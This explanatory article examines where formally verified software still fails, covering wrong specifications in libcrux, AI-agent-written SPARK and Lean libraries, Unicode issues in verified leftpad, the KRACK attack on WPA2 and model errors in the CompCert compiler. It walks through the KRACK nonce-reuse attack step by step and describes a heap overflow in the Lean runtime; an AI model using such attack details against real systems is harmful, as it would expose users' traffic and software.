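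The trouble began with a fault outside the verified core. According to Symbolic Software, Filippo Valsorda reported in November 2025 that libcrux produced different public keys and signatures from the same starting value on two kinds of ARM computer. The fault was in the library's layer of intrinsics, which are functions that a compiler turns directly into particular processor instructions. Some processors lack an instruction that speeds up SHA-3, a standard method for computing digests of data. On those processors, libcrux used a software substitute that passed on the wrong arguments.

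The security advisory, GitLab's *libcrux incorrectly calculates on aarch64* (2025), describes the substitute as unverified and lists corrupted digests, wrong shared secrets and invalid signatures among the effects. RustSec (2025), a database of vulnerabilities in Rust packages, published the same advisory on 4 December. Version 0.0.4 of the intrinsics package fixed the fault.

In early February 2026 Symbolic Software published further faults in Cryspen's libraries. Bhargavan (2026), Cryspen's chief research scientist, replied a week later in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. He wrote that over a decade bugs had repeatedly appeared in unverified components, while large verified components had remained free of them. He acknowledged the intrinsics fault, which he had introduced himself, and another in an unverified wrapper. He stressed that libcrux was a young pre-release library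 with only some of its modules verified. He wrote that so far "no bugs have been found in the verified code" and that he would be very interested to hear of any.

Symbolic Software responded with three. The first was in the specification of ML-KEM, a standard method by which two computers agree on a secret key, designed to resist attack by quantum computers. ML-KEM shortens messages by compressing numbers between 0 and 3328 to d bits, and later scales them back up. For a compressed number y, the standard defines the result as 3329 × y / 2ᵈ, rounded to the nearest whole number. To round a division this way, a program adds half the divisor before dividing and then drops the fraction:

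Decompress(y) = ⌊(3329 × y + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ⌋

The libcrux specification added 1664 instead of 2ᵈ⁻¹. The constant 1664 is correct for compression, which divides by 3329, and whoever wrote the specification seems to have copied it from there.

| d | y | Result under the standard | Result under the libcrux specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 832 |
| 1 | 1 | 1665 | 2496 |
| 4 | 1 | 208 | 312 |
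| 10 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 11 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Symbolic Software states that the two disagree on every input for all five values of d it considers (1, 4, 5, 10 and 11). This is true for the first four, but for d = 11 the correct constant is 1024, which is close enough to 1664 that the results differ on only 640 of the 2,048 possible inputs. The error in the specification is still serious.

The second fault was in the specification of encryption. ML-KEM multiplies polynomials in a transformed form, much as engineers handle sound as frequencies, and has to transform the product back before adding anything to it. The specification left out the transformation back. The third fault was a lemma, an intermediate step in a proof, which stated that certain 12-bit numbers fit in a single bit. It too looked like a copying mistake, this time from the lemma for 1-bit numbers.

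The program was correct in both places where the specification was wrong. It used the right rounding constant and transformed the product back, and an English comment in the code correctly described the second operation. An attempt to prove that this code met its specification should therefore have failed. But Cryspen's build settings made the proof tool admit the relevant module, which means it accepted the module's proofs without checking them, although a status page listed the module as verified. The wrong constant had been in the specification since its first version in August 2024, and was found only a year and a half later, by a sceptical reader with the standard at hand.

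Bhargavan made his statement before this post appeared, so he was not responding to it. But he had already conceded that specifications can be wrong. He helped build HACL*, an older verified library. In its nine years of use, its developers twice found bugs in the specifications and had to change the code and proofs. More often, users found bugs in the roughly 1,800 lines of unverified C that accompany about 135,000 lines generated from verified code. This pattern favours the reduction hypothesis, but it comes from one developer's recollection of his own project, not a systematic count.

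Later counts by the critic, Nadim Kobeissi of Symbolic Software, show a similar pattern. *Verification Theatre*, his 2026 preprint, counts thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library: nine in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) counts sixteen across six Cryspen projects. Kobeissi's main complaint is that Cryspen did not make clear which of its code was verified. The known damage to users, including decryption failures in the messaging app Signal, came from the unverified code.

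### An encoding that was right for the smallest case

People wrote the specifications in the examples so far. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) describes AI agents that wrote security software along with its specifications and proofs. The agents, which ran on GPT-5.5 and later on Claude Opus 4.8, worked in SPARK, a version of Ada made for verification. They wrote most of a 77,700-line collection, and the proof tool GNATprove proved all 49,280 logical conditions it generated. Philipp, who works at the German security company secunet, gave the agents general directions and reviewed the results, but wrote none of the code or proofs.

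One program implemented FrodoKEM, another method for agreeing on a key that should resist quantum computers. FrodoKEM comes in several sizes, called parameter sets. Its Encode routine packs the bits of a message into a grid of numbers, and the parameter set determines how many bits go into each number. The agent's version always packed two, which is correct only for the smallest set.

GNATprove accepted the routine, and the program passed the official test vectors (inputs published with their correct outputs) for the smallest set. Only the test vectors for the larger sets exposed the error.

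Philipp presents this as a correct proof of a wrong specification, but his own summary of the collection suggests that the specification was incomplete. For FrodoKEM, the agent had proved only the absence of run-time errors, such as overflows or reads outside an array, and packing too few bits causes none of these. The agent had misread the standard, and the proof could still succeed because no clause in the formal specification required two bits.

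A stronger specification might not have helped if the same agent had written it, since the agent could have put two bits in the specification too. Philipp similarly points out that if one agent writes both a program and its tests, a single misunderstanding can affect both, and the tests will pass. In libcrux, by contrast, the code and the specification disagreed, so an honest attempt at the proof would have found the problem.

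Another fault in the collection got past the proofs in a similar way. In a program for SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, the agent swapped two fields in the formula for deriving session keys. The opening handshake still worked because it does not use those keys, but the first encrypted message failed when Philipp's program connected to OpenSSH, an independent implementation.

Philipp proposes that standards bodies publish formal specifications alongside their prose and test vectors, so that nobody has to translate the standard again. A shared specification would have many more readers than a private one, and implementers could prove their code against it. It could still be wrong, because even experts make mistakes in this kind of translation, as one did with the libcrux constant.

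### Where the corrections came from

Running the proof would have revealed the error in the ML-KEM constant, because the constant conflicts with a correct program. Correct programs do satisfy the second clause of the prime test and Amazon's buffer invariant, so repeating a proof against either one with the same tool and assumptions will succeed every time.

Some source of information other than the specification and its proof usually exposed errors like these. The source was a set of published answers for FrodoKEM, a rival implementation for the SSH program, and a student with no preconceived solution in mind for the magic square. Priya and colleagues had no standard to consult for aws-c-common, so they changed the assumptions instead, by letting memory allocation fail, removing a restriction on the inputs, or replacing a stand-in with the real function.

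Cryptography has an unusual amount of independent evidence, because its standards include exact formulas and test vectors, and several teams implement each one. Most software has nothing comparable. Outside researchers studying Amazon's library found six errors in a year split between moving the proofs to other tools, improving SeaHorn and checking the specifications. They wrote that they do not know what bugs remain.

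## Specifications that leave something out

A sceptical reader found the wrong rounding constant in libcrux by comparing it with the standard. When a clause is missing, there is no text to compare. The proof doesn't reveal the omission either, since a missing clause only makes the specification easier to satisfy. Coverage reports and checks for unreachable assertions don't help, because they examine only existing assertions.

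### Padding text to a fixed width

Leftpad is a small function that adds characters to the left of a text until it reaches a given length. Padding "cat" to length 5 with hyphens gives "--cat". The programmer Hillel Wayne collects formally verified versions in a project called Let's Prove Leftpad. In *Breaking “provably correct” Leftpad*, Plant ran four of them on six short texts, padding each to length 10, and compared the results with what he thought a user would expect.

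| Text | Hyphens expected | Haskell and Lean | Java | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A treble clef | 9 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| An Egyptian hieroglyph | 9 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Å, as a letter plus a separate ring | 9 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| A Hebrew letter with three marks | 9 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| résumé, each é as one code point | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| résumé, each é as a letter plus an accent | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Unicode, the international standard for text, assigns numbers called code points to letters, accents and other marks. Haskell and Lean count code points. Java counts 16-bit units, and the treble clef takes two. The Rust version counted bytes, and the clef takes four. Plant admits that he picked the less flattering of two ways to run the Rust version; the other would have matched Haskell and Lean. The last two rows look identical on screen, but none of the verified programs adds the same amount of padding to both.

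All of these programs meet their specifications. Wayne's *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (Computer Things, 2025) explains that the proofs establish that the length of the result is the larger of n and the length of the input, for whatever "length" means in that language. They don't establish that the result fills n spaces on the screen. One could also call the length clause wrong, since it counts code points or bytes where a user would count characters. Whether the clause is wrong or the specification leaves something out depends on whether anyone meant the clause to be about the screen.

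Wayne gives four reasons why a proof may cover a weaker property than people need. Someone may use the code for a purpose its authors didn't have in mind. The stronger property may be too hard to prove, for example if it covers all of Unicode, whose core specification runs to 1,243 pages. It may be too hard to express, for example if it concerns how wide text looks, since in many fonts five vertical bars take up less room than five capital Ms. Or people may overlook something, as they did when they proved binary search correct for integers of unlimited size and forgot that sums on a real machine can overflow. Only the last reason is an oversight, but an outsider can't tell which of the four applies.

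Plant also had ChatGPT write a version in Swift, with no proof, and it gave the expected output for all six texts because Swift happens to count characters as readers perceive them. But this result depended on his choice of examples. He left out flag symbols because they take up double width, and he found that Swift counts some invisible characters he would want to ignore. According to Wayne, the padding functions built into Python and JavaScript have similar problems.

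### A compression library written and proved by AI agents

The lean-zip library is a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, in the language of the proof assistant Lean. Ten AI agents wrote it and proved it. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, presented the result in February. One of its main theorems states that for any data smaller than a gigabyte, at any compression level,

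decompress(compress(data)) = data.

Gerhart's absurd program test shows that this equation is incomplete, because a program that returns its input unchanged for both compression and decompression satisfies it. Other proofs in lean-zip deal with the compression format itself, so the agents did not rely on the equation alone. The equation also covers only the decompression of files that lean-zip has compressed, whereas an attacker can send a file that no legitimate compressor produced.

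*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!) describes how a blogger tested the library with such files in April 2026. The blogger removed the theorems, specifications and documentation so that Claude, the AI agent doing the testing, would not learn that people considered the code correct and give up early. Claude set up 16 fuzzers to feed altered inputs to six parts of the library, including ZIP extraction, gzip decompression and compression. It also wrote 48 files by hand, modelled on known attacks against zlib.

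The fuzzers ran for about 19 hours, executed the code 105,823,818 times and found no memory error in the library's own code. Claude, which didn't know about the proofs, rated it among the most memory-safe code it had analysed. The theorems about compression explain only part of this good result. Claude attributed the safety to Lean's type system, which also protects code that nobody has proved anything about. Fuzzers of this kind look for crashes and misuse of memory, so they would mostly miss a wrong output.

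Four inputs did crash the program, and investigating them revealed two bugs. One was in the archive parser, which reads the header of a ZIP file. The header gives the size of the compressed data, and the parser requested that much memory without checking it against the size of the file. A 156-byte file could list a data size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) and make the program run out of memory and stop. This is a denial of service, an attack that makes software unavailable. The ordinary unzip program checks the size first.

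No theorem covered the archive parser. The blogger, who was looking for gaps, had at first mistakenly described the stripped-down library, including its ZIP handling, as "purely the verified code".

The other bug was in the Lean runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on for tasks such as reserving memory. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes, with the extra 24 for its own records. It calculated this sum in 64-bit arithmetic, which wraps round to 0 at 2⁶⁴. If n was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wrapped round to 23, so the runtime reserved only 23 bytes but allowed the program to read up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes of data into that space. The data could then spill into neighbouring memory, a heap overflow that attackers can sometimes use to take control of a program. Five lines of Lean were enough to trigger the bug, which affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time.

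Contrary to what the blog post's title suggests, the proof did not fail, and the blogger agrees that both bugs lay outside what the proofs cover. Proof checking itself has failed in other cases, though not in lean-zip. In July 2026, someone published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, and Lean's proof checker accepted it. According to Openwall (2026), the same blogger traced this to a bug in the checker. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) demonstrated a bug that let a bogus proof pass as checked.

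However, anyone who runs lean-zip on a ZIP file also runs the parser and the runtime, so "verified" describes only part of what they use. Defending the proof this way requires listing the functions it covers, and users needed that list beforehand.

The two bugs also call for different remedies. The overflow broke an environment assumption that every Lean proof about running code makes, namely that the runtime reserves the memory a program asks for. The denial of service happened because the specification lacked a clause forbidding the parser to request more data than the file contains. That clause would also have stopped this kind of ZIP file from reaching the fault in the runtime.

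Without a matching test of the C version of zlib, the two bugs can't decide between reduction and displacement.

### The Wi-Fi handshake

Most Wi-Fi networks have relied on a security protocol called WPA2. It starts with a four-message handshake in which a device and the network's access point prove to each other that they know a shared secret, such as one derived from the Wi-Fi password, and agree on a fresh key. An encryption method then uses the key to protect the traffic.

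*A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He et al., 2005) proved that the WPA2 handshake authenticates both sides and produces a secret key. Other researchers had proved the encryption secure, provided that no packet number repeats under the same key. When an examiner at his doctoral defence in July 2016 asked whether WPA2 was secure, Mathy Vanhoef thought it was. He recalls in *KRACKing WPA2 by Forcing Nonce Reuse* (2017) that nobody had attacked it successfully in 14 years and that it was "proven secure". In 2017, he and Frank Piessens showed how to break it.

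The condition about packet numbers is needed because the device encrypts each packet with a keystream, a string of bits computed from the key and the packet number. Two packets with the same key and number get the same keystream. To encrypt a message, the device flips each bit where the keystream has a 1. Suppose the keystream is 0110. The message 1010 becomes 1100, and the message 0011 becomes 0101. An eavesdropper who sees 1100 and 0101 can write 1 wherever they differ and 0 elsewhere, which gives 1001. The keystream cancels out, so 1001 also marks where the original messages differ. If the eavesdropper knows or guesses that one message was 1010, flipping its first and last bits reveals the other, 0011.

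The packet number normally starts at 0 when the device installs the key (starts encrypting with it) and goes up by one with each packet. The device installs the key after the third message of the handshake and sends the fourth as confirmation. Vanhoef and Piessens's attack works as follows.

1. The attacker, positioned between the device and the access point, blocks the fourth message.
2. The access point receives no confirmation and sends the third message again, as the Wi-Fi standard allows, because radio messages sometimes get lost.
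3. The device installs the same key again and sets the packet number back to 0.
4. Its next packets repeat keystreams that it has already used, so the attacker can start to decrypt them.

The theorem about the handshake is still true, because the attacker never learns the key. The theorem about encryption is also true, because it applies only if packet numbers don't repeat. But proving that the traffic is secret also requires showing that no device ever uses the same packet number twice with the same key. Nobody had proved this, and it was false. Researchers had examined the handshake and the encryption separately, but apparently "nobody looked closely at the two components as they were connected together", as the cryptographer Matthew Green wrote in *Falling through the KRACKs* (Cryptography Engineering, 2017).

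de Moura argues that verified components fit together correctly by construction if each has a proof against a shared specification. WPA2 doesn't contradict this, because its two parts had no shared specification. If someone had tried to derive the secrecy of the traffic from the two theorems in a proof assistant, the condition on packet numbers would have remained as an unproved goal. But someone first has to decide that the secrecy of the traffic is the theorem to prove.

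The proofs could not have exposed the attack, because their models of the handshake were too simple. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11’s WPA2*, give three reasons why the 2005 proof by He et al. missed it, each sufficient on its own. The proof did not consider the properties of the encryption, it left out every counter except one for group messages, and it treated the protocol as a single sequence of steps, without the repeated messages that reset a counter.

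Another proof came close to stating the missing property. In *A Modular Security Analysis of EAP and IEEE 802.11*, Brzuska and Jacobsen analysed the same handshake, and their general description of a protocol states, "we assume that the session key π.k is set only once." The remark concerns a variable in their mathematical model, and they had no reason to discuss what a phone does when a message arrives twice. Still, a reader who asked whether real devices set the key only once would have been closer to finding the attack. Wayne notes that one can likewise blame the error in the binary search example on either the property or a false assumption that integers never overflow.

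*Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability*, a post by the formal verification company Galois, defends the proofs. It argues that they didn't cover the behaviour behind the attack, that this was "not an oversight, it is intentional", and that every proof is one part of a larger security argument. According to the post, the mistake is to announce "we have proved this protocol secure" after proving something narrower. The title of the 2005 paper is an example, since it describes the work as a correctness proof of 802.11i, a standard that includes the encryption as well as the handshake.

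The defence holds for the theorem that the key stays secret, but Galois went too far in writing that, as far as anyone knew, the models used in the proofs matched the standard. Cremers and colleagues later pointed out that the 2005 proof relies on the group counter only increasing, which is false for devices that follow the standard. So that proof contained a false statement about real devices as well as an omission.

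The standards body adopted a countermeasure to the attack on WPA2, but Vanhoef and Piessens (2018), in *Release the Kraken*, bypassed it by combining handshake messages with those that devices use to enter and leave a sleep mode. They concluded that preventing the attacks was harder than expected and recommended formal modelling. Cremers and colleagues then built a model that includes the counters, the repeated messages and the sleep mode. Without the patches, the model shows the attack. They proved that the keys stay secret if a device never resets the packet number of a key it is already using and deletes the group key before it goes to sleep. Showing that packet numbers never repeat, which earlier proofs had left out, was by far the most complicated part of proving the device's own key secret.

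### When an omission is a defect

Wayne observes that in everyday use a bug is anything that makes someone say the program isn't working right. That standard is too broad for specifications, since people can always ask for more than a specification contains, so every specification would be defective. But if only the written text counts, no omission can be a defect, and the program that returns an empty list would be a satisfactory sorting program.

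A workable criterion between these is that an omission is a defect in the specification if, when people offered the proved system for some use, that use depended on the missing property and someone had already said so where the specification's writers could be expected to look. Otherwise, the complaint is a new demand. The evidence has to predate the failure, because afterwards almost any property seems obvious. Keeping hindsight out means the rule will miss some properties that people wanted but never wrote down.

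The denial of service in lean-zip is a defect by this test. A program that opens ZIP files must handle untrusted files, and the danger was already publicly known. Launchpad's *CVE 2021-36090* records the same failure in another library, where a very small ZIP file could make the program reserve memory until it ran out. The ordinary unzip program already had the check. The defect is in the specification of lean-zip as a tool for ZIP files. The theorem about compressing and decompressing data does not cover archives, so it needs no change. If the agents' work had been offered only as a compression routine, with the parser left to others, safe handling of untrusted ZIP files would have been a new demand.

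The result for leftpad is the opposite. The proofs were part of a project that Wayne started because it was funny, and Plant concedes that leftpad has no stated purpose. He assumed that it is meant to line up text in columns, which is reasonable, but a programmer might equally want to fill a field of exactly ten code points. The built-in functions of Python and JavaScript share the behaviour he criticised, which suggests that many programmers tolerate it. Plant's demand is therefore new. It would not be new if a company sold one of these functions for aligning names on printed forms, because Unicode's own documents explain that one visible character can consist of several code points.

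WPA2 is the clearest defect of the three. Its purpose is to keep traffic secret, and the proofs of its encryption already included the condition that packet numbers must not repeat. Anyone who combined those proofs with the handshake proof could have seen that this condition was missing from the latter. The defect is in what people took to be the specification of WPA2 as a whole. The handshake theorem was adequate for the narrower question of whether the key stays secret, so Galois can be right about the theorem even though users had reason to complain.

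The date matters because knowledge changes. Attackers can sometimes work out a secret from how long a computation takes. By this criterion, a specification that ignored timing before anyone had described such attacks was not defective, but the same specification would be defective today for software that handles cryptographic keys. Other cases depend on what people were told to expect. For example, the specification of the verified distributed system IronFleet did not guarantee that each request takes effect exactly once.

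The criterion is weakest for new kinds of system. ZIP parsers had a history of attacks, and WPA2's encryption had a published condition that someone could check. If nobody has built anything similar, there may be no earlier failure or stated condition to consult, so a harmful omission could count as a new demand.

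## Wrong models of the machine in a verified compiler

People usually prove things about source code, which a compiler then translates into processor instructions. If the compiler mistranslates the code, the program that runs is no longer the program in the proof. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) calls such bugs insidious because they evade both code review and formal verification. Verifying the compiler takes most of it out of the trusted computing base. But a theorem about the compiler's output needs a formal description of the processor, and that description is an environment assumption that somebody has to write correctly.

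### What CompCert proves

CompCert is a compiler for C. Its developers, led by Xavier Leroy, wrote most of it in the proof assistant Coq and first released it publicly in 2008. It produces assembly code, a textual form of processor instructions, for ARM, PowerPC, RISC-V and x86.

Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) summarise CompCert's correctness theorem in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*. If CompCert successfully compiles a program, and the program runs without undefined behaviour, the assembly code has the same observable behaviour as the source. Undefined behaviour is anything for which the C standard sets no requirements, such as reading past the end of an array. Observable behaviour is mainly the sequence of calls to functions outside the program.

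The theorem compares what the source does according to a formal model of C with what the assembly code does according to a formal model of the processor. It does not show that either model is accurate.

CompCert translates a program in many passes, through a series of intermediate languages that each have a formal model of their own. Monniaux and Six (2021), in *Simple, light, yet formally verified, global common subexpression elimination*, explain how to prove a pass correct. The prover defines a relation ~ that matches states of the program before the pass with states of the program after it. In the simplest case, the proof then shows that

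if σ₁ ~ σ₂ and σ₁ → σ₁′, then σ₂ → σ₂′ for some σ₂′ with σ₁′ ~ σ₂′

or in words, that whenever the old program takes a step, the new one can take a step that keeps the two matched. If they match at the start, they match throughout. Even simple passes can need long proofs. Inlining, which replaces a call to a function with the function's body, takes about 560 lines of code and 2,100 lines of proof.

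Some passes use unproved code for the difficult work and a proved checker to check the result. For example, the unproved code might decide how to rearrange a loop, and the checker accepts the new loop only if it behaves the same as the old one. A mistake in the unproved code can then make the compiled program slower but not wrong.

The proof doesn't cover the two ends of the compiler. At the front, unproved code reads the source text, splits it into symbols and works out the type of each expression (elaboration). Parts of this front end have since been verified. At the back, unproved code expands some compound instructions into sequences of machine instructions and prints the result as text. An ordinary assembler and linker, usually from an unverified compiler such as GCC, then turn that text into an executable file.

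### Random programs against eleven compilers

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues describe three years of testing with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared checksums of the program's variables. If one compiler's checksum differed from the rest, that compiler was probably at fault. This method needs no list of correct answers, but it works only if each program has a single meaning. Csmith therefore had to avoid 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 cases in which the C standard lets compilers choose, such as the order of evaluating a function's arguments.

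Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. The GCC developers classified 25 of the bugs as serious enough to block a release.

The most common cause was a wrong safety check, the test a compiler uses to decide whether it may apply an optimisation. A compiler may shorten "x = a or x < b" to "x < b" if a is less than b, because the first condition is then redundant. LLVM, another widely used compiler, did this to "x = 0 or x < −3". Its check compared 0 and −3 as unsigned numbers, and a 32-bit −3 read as unsigned is 4,294,967,293, so 0 counted as the smaller number. When x is 0, the original condition is true but the shortened one is false. In a verified compiler, the developer would have to prove that the check is strong enough, and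 the proof would fail for this check.

### CompCert's results

The first wrong-code error that Csmith exposed in CompCert involved a one-line function, which takes an unsigned number x and returns the value of

−1 <= (1 && x).

In C, "1 && x" is 0 if x is 0 and 1 otherwise, and the result is a signed integer. Since −1 is less than both, the function should always return 1. CompCert 1.6 for PowerPC produced code that returned 0, which is the result an unsigned comparison would give, because it converts −1 to 4,294,967,295. This error and five others like it were in the unproved front end, so the proved passes correctly translated a program that was already wrong.

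Two more bugs came from the model of the PowerPC processor. When a function starts, it reserves space for its variables by moving the stack pointer, a register that marks the end of the memory in use. CompCert produced an instruction to move the pointer by −44,432 bytes. The real instruction has only 16 bits for this number, so the number can't go below −32,768. CompCert's model set no limit, so the instruction worked in the model.

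The developers had left the limit out because they assumed the assembler would reject any number that was too large. It did, so compilation failed instead of producing a wrong program. An assembler that kept only the lowest 16 bits would have turned −44,432 into +21,104 and moved the stack pointer in the wrong direction.

As of early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors, though Yang and colleagues had spent about six CPU-years searching for them. They stressed that CompCert had none of the bugs they had found in the middle stages of every other compiler, where most optimisation happens.

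| Compiler | Wrong-code bugs | Crashes and rejected code |
|---|---|---|
| GCC | 29 | 50 |
| GCC, bugs that appear with optimisation off | 2 | 2 |
| LLVM | 66 | 136 |
| LLVM, bugs that appear with optimisation off | 9 | 10 |
| CompCert | 6 | A handful of crashes, and 2 bugs that the assembler caught |

Unlike the studies of Amazon's library and lean-zip, this one tested verified and unverified software that does the same job. Its results suggest that verification reduced the number of bugs rather than moving them elsewhere. Among the bugs that Yang and colleagues could locate, 49 of 66 in GCC and 75 of 159 in LLVM were in the middle passes. They found none in CompCert's middle passes, and there is no sign that a similar number had moved to its edges.

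The comparison is not perfectly even. CompCert optimises less than GCC or LLVM, and its six wrong-code bugs are no fewer than GCC had with optimisation off. The proof's advantage therefore shows mainly in optimisation, where the other compilers had most of their bugs. Csmith was also designed to test the middle of a compiler. It didn't generate floating-point numbers, strings, unions or recursive functions, so it tested CompCert's unproved ends less heavily than the part the proof covers.

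### Extending the proof

Partly in response to the six front-end errors, Leroy extended the verified part of CompCert to cover C's implicit conversions between integer types. According to CompCert's news page, the project later added a full formal treatment of floating-point arithmetic in 2012, a verified parser in 2014, a verified type checker in 2015 and verified bit fields in 2021.

Bit fields let a programmer pack several small numbers into one machine word. Until 2021, CompCert handled them with an optional, unproved step that rewrote them as simpler operations. The notes for version 3.3 (CompCert, 2018) list a fix for wrong code in unions that contain several bit fields. Bringing bit fields into the proof required a formal definition of their meaning, which is also flawed. Monniaux and Boulmé explain that if a program writes to a bit field in an uninitialised word, the model treats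 the whole word as undefined, including the bits just written. CompCert's reference interpreter then stops and reports an error in a correct program.

They know of no pass that turns this flaw into wrong code. The change moved the misspecification into the model of C, but it was a net gain because the new error is smaller and proved code replaced unproved code that had produced wrong results.

### Errors at the end of the compiler

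CompCert's developers Leroy, Blazy and colleagues (2016), in *CompCert*, describe the compiler as verified "to be exempt from miscompilation". Monniaux and Boulmé examined everything this claim depends on, in the official releases and in two extended versions. One extended version, CompCert-KVX, adds optimisations and support for a Kalray processor.

None of the problems they found were in the verified parts. Most were in the last stage, which expands and prints instructions. They knew of no wrong code caused by the translation from Coq into OCaml, and they thought it very unlikely that a CompCert developer would stumble into one of the occasional bugs in Coq's proof checker.

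The printing code is a long list of cases, one for each instruction. The assembler rejects malformed instructions, but it accepts a valid instruction that isn't the one intended. CompCert printed some fused multiply-add instructions, which compute a × b + c in one step, with their arguments in the wrong order. If a, b and c are 2, 3 and 4, the result should be 10, but swapping the last two arguments would give 11. CompCert-KVX printed "nand" as "and", which inverts every bit of the result. Compilers rarely use either instruction, so these errors went unnoticed for a while. Randomly generated programs exposed the error in "nand".

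A more serious error affected memory copying. CompCert uses a compound instruction to copy a block of known size, for example when a program assigns one structure to another. Unproved code expands this instruction into loads and stores, choosing a sequence according to the block's size, its alignment and the registers that hold the addresses. If the sequence puts temporary data in a register that still holds an address, it overwrites the address. An incorrect test for whether two registers were the same led CompCert to produce wrong code for ARM, 64-bit ARM, PowerPC and RISC-V. The affected programs compiled, assembled and linked without warning.

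This contradicts the phrase "exempt from miscompilation" if the phrase describes the whole compiler, but it doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers compilation only as far as the compound instruction. Monniaux and Boulmé propose a separate compound instruction for each sequence, with fixed registers and explicit limits on size and alignment. Code proved correct could then choose among them, and developers could test each expansion separately. They regard the mistakes as ordinary software engineering problems that systematic testing would catch.

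### Registers wrongly declared untouched

Expanding a compound instruction often requires a few registers for temporary results. CompCert's processor model lists the registers that each compound instruction may overwrite. These lists are in a Coq file and the expansions are in OCaml, so the developers have to keep the two consistent by hand. Monniaux and Boulmé report corrections to several of these lists for ARM, 64-bit ARM and RISC-V, where the model treated a register as unchanged although the real code overwrote it.

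Apparently, none of these errors could produce a wrong program at the time, because CompCert never kept anything it needed later in the registers concerned. But they could have turned a future improvement into a bug. When one function calls another, the processor stores the return address in a particular register. A function that makes further calls has to save this address in memory, since each call overwrites the register. A function that makes no calls, known as a leaf function, can leave the address in the register. Many compilers make leaf functions faster by omitting the save and restore, but CompCert did so only on PowerPC, and only in part.

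Suppose a developer had added this optimisation for RISC-V.

1. The developer writes a pass that removes the save and restore from leaf functions.
2. The proof has to show that the return address is still in its register when the function ends.
3. According to the model, no instruction in a leaf function overwrites that register, so the proof succeeds.
4. On a real processor, one of the wrongly described instructions uses the register for a temporary result, and the function jumps to whatever that result happens to be.

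The optimisation is standard and its proof would have been valid, but the compiler would have produced wrong code. A reviewer of the new pass would have found nothing wrong with it, because the mistake was in a file written earlier.

Let G be the set of assembly programs that the compiler can produce, and D the set of assembly programs on which the model and the real processor disagree. An error in the model causes wrong code only if G and D overlap. If they don't, the error is latent, and no amount of testing compiled programs will reveal it. Each new optimisation adds programs to G, and its correctness proof does not show whether any of them are in D.

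In CompCert-KVX, a reasonable reading of the processor's manual led to a wrong model of the machine. The Kalray processor has a speculative load, which returns 0 when the address is invalid, where a normal load would stop the program. The model followed the manual and returned 0 for every invalid address. But in CompCert an address is invalid if it lies outside a variable's own block of memory, while the processor checks only whether the address lies in a valid page, which is much larger. Just past the end of an array, the model therefore returned 0 when the processor could return whatever was stored there. An optimisation that relied on the 0 would have been proved correct even though it was wrong on the real processor.

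The developers replaced the 0 with "undefined", which stands for any value a real processor might produce. The new model assumes less about the hardware, so it supports fewer optimisations, but the hardware is much less likely to violate it.

Other errors in the models went unnoticed for longer. The CompCert release notes *Release 3.5, 2019-02-27* (2019) list two, one about how PowerPC uses register 0 in an address and one about a flag that x86 sets when it compares floating-point numbers. In both cases, according to the notes, the generated code was correct but "was proved correct against the wrong specification". A 2022 release corrected the RISC-V model's treatment of "not a number", the value that marks an invalid floating-point result.

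Barany, in *A more precise, more correct stack and register model for CompCert*, found a lemma, essentially unchanged since 2006, stating that if a program writes any value to any register and then reads the register, it gets the value back. This is true in a model where a register can hold anything, but it implies that a 32-bit register can store a 64-bit number. Barany noticed the problem only because he was adding support for a processor that stores large numbers in pairs of registers, so he had to consider register sizes. He also found that the model could rebuild a full 64-bit value from just one of its bytes.

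Testing can find latent errors if people test the model itself. In *An Executable Semantics for CompCert C*, Campbell turned the model of C into a program that can run test cases, and found mistakes in both the model and the compiler. Monniaux and Boulmé consider checking CompCert's model of the processor against real hardware the most useful thing CompCert's developers could do next. Others have already tested a formal model of ARM against ARM's own test suite, but CompCert can't use that model directly because its own is more abstract. Monniaux and Boulmé add that academic work tends to concentrate on removing the need to trust Coq's translation into OCaml, where they found no bugs.

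### Bugs reported from 2023 to 2026

Recent release notes show faults in the same places. According to CompCert's news page, version 3.13 (July 2023) fixed minor issues in the unverified front end. In May 2024 the developers corrected a wrong instruction for reserving stack space on x86 under Windows and a misprinted ARM register, according to notes republished by NewReleases. CompCert's notes for version 3.16 (September 2025) list errors in reading declarations, initial values and compiler directives. Version 3.17 (February 2026) fixed how CompCert interprets switch cases, some arithmetic it does at compile time, and addresses in a form that 64-bit ARM doesn't support.

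The PowerPC problem of 2011, a number too large for its field, has recurred on other processors. AbsInt's *CompCert Release 17.10* (2017), the notes for the commercial edition, describes an overflow on ARM when a function's stack frame reaches 4 kilobytes. Monniaux and Boulmé found another case on 64-bit ARM, and the notes of May 2024 mention one more on ARM. AbsInt's *CompCert Release 23.10* (2023) changes the order of constants in the generated code to avoid offsets that are too large. Each processor has its own limits for each kind of instruction, so correcting the model of one processor doesn't correct the model of another.

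Monniaux and Boulmé write that many orders of magnitude fewer bugs have been found in CompCert than in usual compilers. Part of this difference must come from GCC having far more users, but that did not affect the Csmith study because the testers looked for the bugs themselves. *Keel* (2026) describes a newer test with a similar result, on two checkers for code that runs inside the Linux kernel, one proved and one unproved. Its developers gave both checkers the same 64 million altered inputs. The proved checker never crashed, while the test exposed five bugs in the unproved one.

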